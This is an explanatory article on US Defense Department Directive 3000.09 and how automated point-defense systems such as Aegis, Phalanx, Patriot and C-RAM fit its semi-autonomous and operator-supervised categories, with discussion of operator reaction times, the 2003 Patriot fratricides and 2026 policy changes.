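# Existing Defensive Weapons under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023

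## The defensive weapons and the directive that came after them

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US military's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. Weapons intended for certain uses are exempt from this review. One such use is a kind of defense that US forces had automated decades before 2012, in which a gun or missile battery shoots down incoming weapons faster than a crew could by hand.

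### Why the military automated point defense

Point defense protects one ship, base or small area from incoming weapons. Navies began to automate it because anti-ship missiles let small, cheap boats destroy much larger warships from beyond the range of their guns. Egypt demonstrated this on 21 October 1967, when its patrol boats at Port Said fired Soviet-built Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* and sank it, killing 47 of the crew.

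The difficulty is mostly the lack of time. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A ship's radar can first detect the missile at a distance of roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. For an antenna at 16 meters and a missile at 4 meters, that is about 25 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in just over 80 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 meters per second covers it in about 25. In that time the crew and its machines have to notice the track, decide that it is hostile and not a friendly aircraft or an airliner, choose a weapon, fire, and check whether the shot worked.

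The problem is worse when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds of attention for each missile. In 80 seconds the operator can deal with five, and a sixth gets through however skilled the operator is. Soviet planners in the Cold War meant to exploit this limit by having bombers, ships and submarines fire many missiles at an American carrier group at the same time. The directive later named both problems in the phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks," without defining either term.

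On land the distances are shorter. A mortar round is in the air for perhaps half a minute, often less, and the defender's radar takes part of that time to calculate where the round will land.

### Aegis and Phalanx, Patriot, C-RAM

The US Navy's defenses were layered. Aegis, the outer layer, entered service in January 1983 with the cruiser *Ticonderoga*. It is a combat system that links a radar, computers that rank threats, and missiles with a range of tens of miles. The radar steers its beam electronically, so it can track more than a hundred objects at once. Aegis shoots at aircraft and anti-ship missiles and, on ships with later upgrades, ballistic missiles.

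How much Aegis does on its own depends on settings that the crew chooses. The crew enters rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that describe a threat by features such as speed, altitude, heading and the lack of a friendly identification signal. In the manual setting, an operator selects a radar track and orders the launch. In semi-automatic operation, the computers prepare the engagement and an operator takes the last step. In the most automatic setting, usually called Auto-Special, the system launches at any track that fits the rules, while the crew watches and can break off the engagement or cut the firing circuit. Published descriptions differ on the names and number of the settings, but in all of them the settings range from a person ordering each launch to the system launching without individual orders.

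Phalanx is the last layer of a ship's defense, used against threats that get past its missiles. The Navy installed the first production model on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980. A six-barreled 20-millimeter gun and its radars share one mount. The radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the system uses the gap between them to correct its aim. The gun reaches about a mile, which leaves about five seconds to fire at a missile traveling at 300 meters per second. The Navy says Phalanx can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill on its own. In automatic mode it does all of this, though the operator can order it to hold fire. In manual mode it does everything up to the shot and then recommends firing, but an operator has to press the button. A later version has an infrared camera for use against small boats and slow aircraft, and an operator picks any surface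 targets.

Two incidents show the risks of standby and automatic modes. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby and never fired. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in an automatic mode when it fired on a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar. The battleship *Missouri* had launched the chaff, and several rounds struck *Missouri*.

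The Army's nearest counterpart to Aegis is Patriot, which became operational in the mid-1980s. A battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and a set of missile launchers. The Army built Patriot to shoot at aircraft, upgraded it in the late 1980s to also engage short-range ballistic missiles, and first used it in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and ranks the tracks, and an operator must order each engagement. In its automatic mode, the system launches at tracks it has classified as threats unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles, which leave operators the least time to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee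 that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

C-RAM, short for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar," is an Army program that includes radars, warning sirens and command links, but most people use the name for the program's gun, a Phalanx on a trailer. The Army sent the gun to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rocket and mortar fire. Its shells self-destruct in the air if they miss, so that they don't fall on surrounding neighborhoods. The gun has the automatic capability of the naval version, but the airspace above it in Iraq was full of friendly helicopters, so Army crews generally kept an operator in the firing sequence, largely to confirm that nothing friendly was in the way. The operator had a few seconds to decide, which was enough time to check for a helicopter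 but hardly enough to judge independently whether the object on the screen was a mortar round.

Phalanx and C-RAM are clearly point defense. Aegis and Patriot can also protect a fleet, a city or a stretch of front, so it is less obvious that everything they do counts as "local" defense. All four systems have a choice of modes. In *Noteworthy*, a commentary on the directive for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2023) observes that Aegis and Patriot have "modes of operation with varying levels of autonomy." Whether a Phalanx mount is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on which mode the crew has put it in, or is supposed to put it in.

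### A directive is an internal order

A Defense Department directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to the people who work under it. Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It is department policy rather than a statute passed by Congress, so the department can rewrite or cancel it. The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review requirements, except the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need."

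US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress that corrects "a number of news reports" on this point. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 to the press, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported. He added that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, meaning laboratory work and field experiments that come before a formal program.

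Congress has since passed laws that require the department to report on the directive and its use, but they do not turn the directive's rules into law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 adds a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029. The act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver. The notice must include the rationale for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The provision's heading refers to the directive as "Department of Defense guidance." None of these requirements obliges the department to keep the senior review.

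That could change in part. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 act in June 2026. The draft would write into statute one of the directive's central phrases, the requirement that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The president can also order a rewrite. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump gave the department, now also called the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026 and calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The yearly review is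 new, although the 2012 text already set a deadline for its own renewal. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 July.

### Who wrote it, and why

Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it on 21 November 2012, and it took effect the same day.

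The directive's opening lines say that it sets policy, assigns responsibilities to particular offices, and provides guidelines to make failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement" rarer and less harmful. A notice that the Federation of American Scientists published the following week quotes the definition of that term, which covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this definition closely. Besides faulty software, the directive lists causes of failure such as human error, breakdowns between operator and machine, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

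The department was not trying to discourage autonomy in general. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that in the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions." Given that advice, the department needed rules on which projects could proceed normally and which should first go to its most senior officials.

On 19 November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any state fielded them. The report discussed Phalanx and C-RAM by name, as automatic defenses that might be steps toward fuller autonomy. The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that also wanted a ban, immediately connected the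 directive to the report. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the department had "quietly released" the directive as news of the report was spreading, and that its approach "seems calculated to preempt" the report's main argument, which was that robots cannot satisfy the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. The directive places the duty to follow them on the people who authorize, direct and operate the weapons, so an argument about what the machines can compute only partly addresses it.

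A working group could not draft such a policy and clear it through the department in two days, so the directive can hardly be a reply to the published report. Gubrud's suspicion is more plausible if it concerns the date of release, or officials who knew which objections were coming. Gubrud's only evidence is the timing and the fit between the two texts.

The directive then stood almost unchanged for ten years. Its original terms required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years; otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022. On 8 May 2017 the department issued Change 1 to the 2012 text, which it described as an administrative change to correct titles and references. The amended version omits the expiry clause but keeps the same rules on which weapons need senior review.

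Kathleen Hicks, a later successor to Carter, approved the full reissue that took effect on 25 January 2023. The date was set mainly by the department's requirement to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) quotes Horowitz as saying in a briefing that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy." Officials gave other reasons for the content. The article also reports that Horowitz wanted language that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand in the same way. The department's news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), quotes an unnamed official who expected artificial intelligence "to play an increasing role in a range of systems." Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and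 refinements." Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one, but thought it an inadequate response to the dangers. For defensive weapons, some of the changes were larger than Horowitz or Human Rights Watch suggested.

### The basic rule

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. Both versions require three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, when full engineering begins, and again before fielding, when the department releases it for operational use, unless it is intended for one of a few listed uses. In 2012 the officials were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Since 2023 they have been the under secretary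 for policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a third who depends on the stage: the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The 2012 version exempts three kinds of weapons from this senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected; supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against certain urgent attacks and do not select people as targets; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The 2023 version added an exemption for the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still pass the department's ordinary approval process for new weapons.

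Early and later commentary sometimes misidentifies the officials who review weapons under the directive. Gubrud counted three under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Scharre lists the Vice Chairman as a reviewer in the 2012 version, but that version lists the Chairman.

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text names Aegis, Patriot or C-RAM, but the second entry in the list of uses describes what these weapons do so closely that readers supplied the names themselves. Gubrud wrote within a week of the signing that the clause was "presumably referring to missile and projectile interception systems." Scharre, who knew more about what the drafters had in mind, uses Aegis and Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes, and Aegis also as an example of a supervised autonomous weapon. These are good grounds for placing the systems under that entry, as most people do, but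 the placement is still an interpretation of the text.

The wording also allows the same weapon to fall under different entries, depending on how the department intends to use it. Just Security gives the recent example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can reportedly carry out an entire attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each strike, so the drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. The question of which entry applies also arises for a Phalanx in manual mode and for a C-RAM gun whose crew always keeps an operator in the firing sequence.

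By November 2012, Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and C-RAM had all been in service for years, Phalanx for more than thirty. The directive calls for senior review at the start of formal development and before first fielding, and the versions then in use had long since passed both stages. Their classification still had a practical effect, because the 2012 text forbids the combatant commands to use a weapon, or modify it for use, outside the listed purposes without the same senior approval. A commander with a Phalanx built in the 1980s therefore had to work out from the definitions which entry on the list covered it.

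## Semi-autonomous weapons and the question of who selects the target

The broadest entry on that list covers semi-autonomous weapons. It applies to attack as well as defense and, unlike the entry for supervised defensive weapons, permits weapons aimed at people. If a Phalanx or a Patriot battery counts as semi-autonomous, it does not have to be defending a crewed ship or base, or facing an urgent attack, to qualify.

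### What the machine may do

Under the 2012 directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if, after activation, it "is intended to only engage" single targets, or particular groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The wording in the 2023 directive is the same except that it omits the word "human".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people *intend* it to do. Summaries tend to omit this difference. The Congressional Research Service and Just Security, for example, both begin quoting the semi-autonomous definition at "only engage," which leaves out the word "intended." A weapon can meet both definitions if its software can choose targets but its designers and commanders intend it to fire only at targets an operator chooses. Since 2023, such a weapon keeps the semi-autonomous exemption only if the department intends none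 of its modes to operate autonomously.

Under the definition, a semi-autonomous system may acquire potential targets (find them with a sensor), track and identify them, cue them to an operator, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot, and guide the weapon onto the target at the end of its flight. The list is explicitly open-ended. The one condition is that the operator keeps control over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups for engagement."

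The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon therefore does not have to fire it. A Patriot operator could select an aircraft and let the computer choose the best moment to launch. Phalanx's manual mode requires somewhat more of the operator than the definition does, because the operator must press a button for each engagement.

The directive's list of semi-autonomous functions mentions prioritizing only for targets already selected. Aegis and Patriot rank tracks before the operator has selected any. Gubrud's 2012 summary of the category omits this distinction and describes the machine as prioritizing "potential targets." Because the list is open-ended, early ranking is probably allowed as part of cueing. But it influences the outcome more than ranking after selection does, since an operator with 15 seconds for each missile will usually choose the track at the top of the screen.

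The 2012 text required weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if the communications link was lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 text does not repeat this rule. The deletion probably changed little, because an uncrewed platform designed to choose new targets after losing its link would fall outside the semi-autonomous definition anyway.

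### Missiles that find the target after launch

Some homing missiles lock on before launch, while the target is in view of the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose. Others lock on after launch. They fly to where the target should be, switch on the seeker and home in on what it finds. No person is choosing between objects at that point, which looks very much like a machine selecting a target.

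The directive still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if forces use tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The basket is the area the seeker can search when it switches on.

The risk that a missile's seeker will confuse another vessel with the target depends heavily on firing procedures, as a rough calculation shows. If an operator selects a warship moving at 30 knots, about 15 meters per second, and the missile takes two minutes to arrive, the ship can be anywhere within 1.9 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 11 square kilometers. If the same missile takes ten minutes, the radius is 9.3 kilometers and the area about 270 square kilometers. With one other vessel for every 100 square kilometers of sea, the seeker would have on average 0.1 other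 vessels to confuse with the target after two minutes and 2.7 after ten. A crew can reduce the risk by firing from closer, using a more recent radar fix, sending the missile updates in flight, or waiting until other shipping has moved away. The directive does not specify how likely the missile must be to hit the selected ship.

The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, falls outside the semi-autonomous category. It detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. Noah Tan's Just Security article describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Like the anti-ship missile's crew, Harpy's crew cannot see the target at the moment of attack, but it has chosen only a kind of object to attack, not a particular one as the missile's crew has.

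Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the AIM-120, a US air-to-air missile, with an imagined successor that uses computer vision to find its target where radio links do not work. With either missile, a commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches it, and nobody can overrule it afterward. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, holds that the only difference is that the seeker is "now smarter." This seems right about who is responsible for the shot, but it does not determine whether the new missile is semi-autonomous or autonomous. The missile is semi-autonomous if the pilot fires it at two particular fighters and procedures keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view. If the pilot instead fires it into an area to hit any enemy fighter it finds there, which a smarter seeker makes more practical, the missile selects the target and is autonomous.

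### From "determination" to "identification"

The analysis so far depends on what "select" means, and the two versions of the directive define it differently. The 2012 version defines target selection as the "determination" that a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged." The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target or specific group of targets "for engagement."

A determination is a decision, but identification can mean either a decision or mere recognition. The ambiguity matters because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself. If a Patriot computer labels a track as a hostile missile and recommends shooting it down, then on a literal reading it has identified a target for engagement, and so has selected it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode would then be neither autonomous, because an operator has to order the launch, nor semi-autonomous,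 because the operator did not select the target.

The 2023 text almost certainly does not mean that, since it still requires operator control over "the decision to select" and distinguishes "potential" targets, which the machine may identify, from targets identified "for engagement." Together, these phrases keep the line at the decision to attack, where it was in 2012. Public comments fit this reading. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz had described the directive's "fundamental approach" as sound in an interview the previous May, before the revision. Human Rights Watch also saw no radical change, and it had every reason to point out any loosening. Neither comment is about this definition specifically, so the support is indirect.

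The change from "determination" to "identification" in the 2023 wording may matter when a person orders a general attack and a machine finds the specific targets. If a commander orders an attack on a tank column and drones later pick out each tank, the commander has made the determination, but the drones are making the identifications. The 2023 wording therefore makes it easier to argue that the drones select the targets.

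### What counts as a specific target group

Both versions allow the operator to select a group of targets instead of selecting each one individually. The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 text defines it as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. The definition excludes general classes and types of target, so an operator may select four bombers approaching from the north but not all bombers of that model.

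This matters for Aegis because the doctrine statements that its crew enters in advance describe a type of threat. Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that the crew selected a target group by entering those statements, so that even Auto-Special was semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules that argument out. The crew can still respond quickly to a large attack. If the radar is tracking six incoming missiles, the operator can select all six as a group and leave the order and timing of the shots to the computer. If a seventh missile comes over the horizon ten seconds later, the operator has to select it separately.

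Tan gives a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and a tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour could be 10 kilometers away. Tan writes that letting the swarm search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. Tan also considers it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then violated the laws of war. Point defense mostly avoids the problem because the radar normally tracks each missile continuously from selection to interception.

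### A crew switches to automatic

The definitions are easiest to see at work when a crew changes modes during an attack. In outline, Aegis and Patriot divide the work in the same way:

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track the object | Computer | Computer |
| Classify it as a threat | Computer | Computer |
| Rank it against other threats | Computer | Computer |
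| Decide to engage this track | Operator | Computer, unless the operator stops it |
| Launch and guide the interceptor | Computer, after the order | Computer |

Suppose the computer proposes two tracks and the operator orders the system to engage both. More missiles then appear, the crew switches to automatic, and the system fires at a third track because it fits the criteria. The operator selected the first two targets, even if the interceptors are still in the air when the mode changes, but nobody selected the third.

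The weapon began operating autonomously slightly earlier, when the crew changed the mode. From then on it could select and attack targets by itself, whether or not a third missile ever came. The system is operator-supervised because the crew can stop a launch. However closely the crew watches, it is not semi-autonomous, because a person no longer has to select the targets.

Horowitz describes the same switch on Phalanx, which the operator makes when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. Horowitz finds human judgment in both the commander's decision to authorize the system's use and the operator's decision to switch it over. Neither decision selects a target, so Horowitz treats Phalanx as an autonomous weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the presence of judgment does not distinguish them.

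### Whether the operator's choice is a real one

Gubrud called it a "conservative (good) policy" to treat a supervised weapon as autonomous even though a person can override it. He was more worried about the semi-autonomous category, and wrote that the directive "basically green-lights" such weapons, including lethal ones, "for all targets."

Gubrud's summary of what the machine may do suggests an objection that he did not develop. A weapon can find, identify, track and rank its targets, time the shot and home in, and still avoid senior review because a person approves each target. If that approval is a formality, the weapon is in effect autonomous, and removing the person might require only a change of settings. Tan observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's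 June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Tan, each drone could then adjust its path after losing its radio signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard vision, and detonate by itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's categories are grounded mainly in the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets "rather than in the technological sophistication of the weapon system." A very capable machine can therefore be semi-autonomous. By intent and design, a semi-autonomous weapon does not attack anything new if its operator is absent, confused or cut off, whereas an automatic one keeps firing until someone stops it.

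The protection an operator adds depends on how often the operator catches the computer's mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the computer labels a passing friendly aircraft as hostile, and *q* the probability that the operator then approves the engagement. The chance of firing on the friendly aircraft is *p* × *q* in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode it is *p*, reduced by however often the crew stops the engagement in time. If *p* is 1 in 100 and *q* is 0.2, the semi-automatic risk is 1 in 500. If the operator approves nearly everything and *q* is 0.95, the risk is about 1 in 105, and the operator selects the target in name only, as in the objection.

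These numbers are invented, but the history of the weapons suggests that *q* varies a lot. The Defense Science Board's finding that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software points to a high value. The C-RAM crews in Iraq, who were looking specifically for friendly helicopters in the line of fire, probably achieved a lower one. Both arrangements can satisfy the semi-autonomous definition, which sets no minimum time or information for a selection. The directive does require training and a display that trained operators can readily understand. Since 2023 the display should also make clear, for instance, which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. These rules should lower *q*, but they set no limit on it. The reply is right that the category marks a real difference in how weapons behave when nobody acts, but it does not show that an approval given in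 a few seconds is worth much.

### Recent proposals to change the definitions

The department evidently missed the White House's deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua story citing the Washington Post, reported that the government had not published a new version by late September. It also reported that US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva that month. One safeguard would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The directive does not require this for all weapons. A person must select the targets for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, but a weapon that does not meet this condition may still be lawful and approved.

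Horowitz had made much the same point in 2025 against officials who spoke of a requirement for a "human in the loop." The phrase does not appear in the directive, and he writes that the omission was intentional. He would drop the language of loops for autonomous weapons because it implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have. The Congressional Research Service still uses "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons. The label fits homing missiles badly, because an operator selects the target but there may be nobody supervising the missile after launch.

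Horowitz prefers the term "human judgment," which describes who is accountable but not who selects the target. He imagines a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside piloted fighters, with authority to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The commander who sent them would be responsible for the attacks. But "enemy bombers" is a class of targets, so under the 2023 definition the drones would select the targets and would need senior review. Horowitz considers that review a light burden, a simple checklist of existing rules. He also reports that many people in the Pentagon believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Where that belief persists, program offices have a reason to keep their weapons labeled semi-autonomous.

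Tan would keep the categories but clarify them. He wants the department to define the limits of a specific target group and to decide where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders fit in the categories. Such an agent may influence the choice of targets long before anyone activates a weapon.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS propose a larger change, which would extend the definition of "autonomous weapon system" to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. They argue that people still apply the term to the drone or munition, although the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets increasingly makes the decision to strike.

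The proposal would change little for Aegis, because the existing definition already covers the whole weapon system, including its computers. It matters more for software that is not part of any one weapon, such as the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that the Pentagon made a program of record in March 2026. The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems," and the department could put such software in that category. Bondar and Mande are less clear about how far they would extend the directive. Their definition still requires that a system select and engage targets without an operator, but they also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction." Software that only recommends targets to an officer meets only the second of these tests.

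## Operator-supervised weapons and the power to stop an engagement

When a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode, the computer chooses the targets and the crew supervises. The 2023 directive calls a weapon used this way an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, defined as an autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements," even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." The 2012 directive used the term "human-supervised" but defined it the same way.

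### A kind of autonomous weapon

Under the directive, every operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that its crew has a way to stop. The definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes supervised weapons, because they too can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation. Many summaries instead place supervised weapons halfway between semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. Just Security, for example, lists the three as the Pentagon's "three levels of autonomy," which fairly describes how much work the crew does but misstates the rules.

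An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use is on the exempt list. Operator supervision helps exempt a weapon only if the weapon is also intended for certain kinds of defense. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop," who watches and can step in. If the department wanted to use the drone that way to attack enemy vehicles, the drone would still need senior review.

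John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, uses "autonomy" more narrowly than the directive does, only for machines that nobody can interrupt. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) therefore calls Patriot's automatic mode "near-autonomous," although it is autonomous under the directive.

The directive's test concerns the weapon's design. An operator need not approve anything or be able to stop every shot in time. The directive does not define "unacceptable levels of damage," but the phrase allows some damage before the operator acts, so a gun that fires at the wrong object for a second and then stops on command might pass. The Department of Defense took a similar view of risk in 2023, when it added to its definition of "failure" that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting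 mission objectives," not avoiding all risk by never firing.

The operator must also be able to stop the weapon when it malfunctions. A key that physically cuts the firing circuit still works when the software fails, but a stop command sent through that software may not. Neither helps an operator who does not know that anything is wrong, as when the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and displays it that way on the screen.

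### How much time the operator has

The rough figures here illustrate what an operator could stop and do not describe any particular ship. With the antenna at 16 meters and the missile at 4 meters, as before, the radar horizon is about 24.7 kilometers away. The table gives the time before the missile hits, first from the horizon and then from 1.5 kilometers, roughly the reach of a gun such as Phalanx.

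| Distance from the ship | Missile at 300 meters per second | Missile at 900 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24.7 km (radar horizon) | 82 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 1.5 km (gun range) | 5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

The operator gets only part of this time. Suppose the interceptor must hit the missile 10 kilometers from the ship. At an average speed of 900 meters per second, it needs about 11 seconds to get there. Against the slower missile, the ship must launch about 38 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon. Against the faster one, it must launch after about 5 seconds, and the radar and computer will use most of that time to establish a track and classify it.

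In the slower case, an operator can realistically veto a single shot, because there is time to check the track's speed and height, look for a friendly identification signal, and ask another ship what it sees. If six missiles arrive together, though, the operator has only about 6 of the 38 seconds for each. In the faster case, the operator has almost no time before launch, so the veto depends on being able to abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can do this.

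Phalanx fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the version, so if an operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and order the gun to hold fire, it will already have fired roughly 75 to 110 rounds. The operator can cut short a 5-second engagement, but a 1.7-second engagement ends at about the moment the operator reacts, so the order can only prevent the next one. Even then, the order can be very valuable. When *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at *Missouri*'s chaff in 1991, a quick order to hold fire could have limited the damage, though it could not have prevented the first shots.

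Against the fastest attacks, the crew's decisive choice is which mode to use, and they make it before any missile appears. Automatic mode risks an engagement that nobody can stop in time, while in standby the ship may be hit without the weapon firing, as *Stark* was. Choosing a mode takes human judgment, but it is hard to call that intervening in an engagement that has not begun.

A Phalanx in automatic mode therefore passes the directive's test easily only if the test applies to a series of engagements and not to each shot. The wording allows this reading, since it refers to "engagements" in the plural and to "levels" of damage. The drafters probably also meant this, because a shot-by-shot test would exclude the close-range guns that the category seems to have been written for. But the reading is lenient, because it lets a weapon count as operator-supervised even if no operator could have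 prevented its first mistake.

An operator who has time to stop an engagement may still be right to let it continue. For example, a track might be either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If the missile will hit unless the ship fires, and the interceptor will destroy whatever it is aimed at, then to minimize expected deaths the operator should stop the engagement only if the chance that the track is an aircraft exceeds 40/42, or about 95 percent. An operator with a few seconds and one screen will rarely be that sure, so a sensible operator will usually let the system fire, no matter how well the stop button works.

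### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although their operators had the power to stop an engagement. On 23 March 2003, a US battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery fired in self-defense, killing both crew members.

Commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, a battery could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready," which apparently gave commanders the chance they wanted to review a target before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare to fire.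 The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for that officer, concluding that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and that the launch crew never knew for certain that it had fired at an F/A-18. The board and Hawley agree that the abort command existed, so this Patriot would have met the definition that the department adopted nine years later. They disagree about whether anyone could have been expected to use the command. Hawley's argument is stronger on the order itself, because the officer either did not know or did not remember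 that "ready" meant "fire." To prevent this kind of confusion, the directive now requires interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The official findings put only part of the blame on automation. The Defense Science Board task force (2005), in the public summary of its report on Patriot, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone." This limits supervision, because a crew that sees only what its own computer shows has little basis for overruling it.

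The summary's third finding was that Patriot's operating rules did not fit the war. They were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

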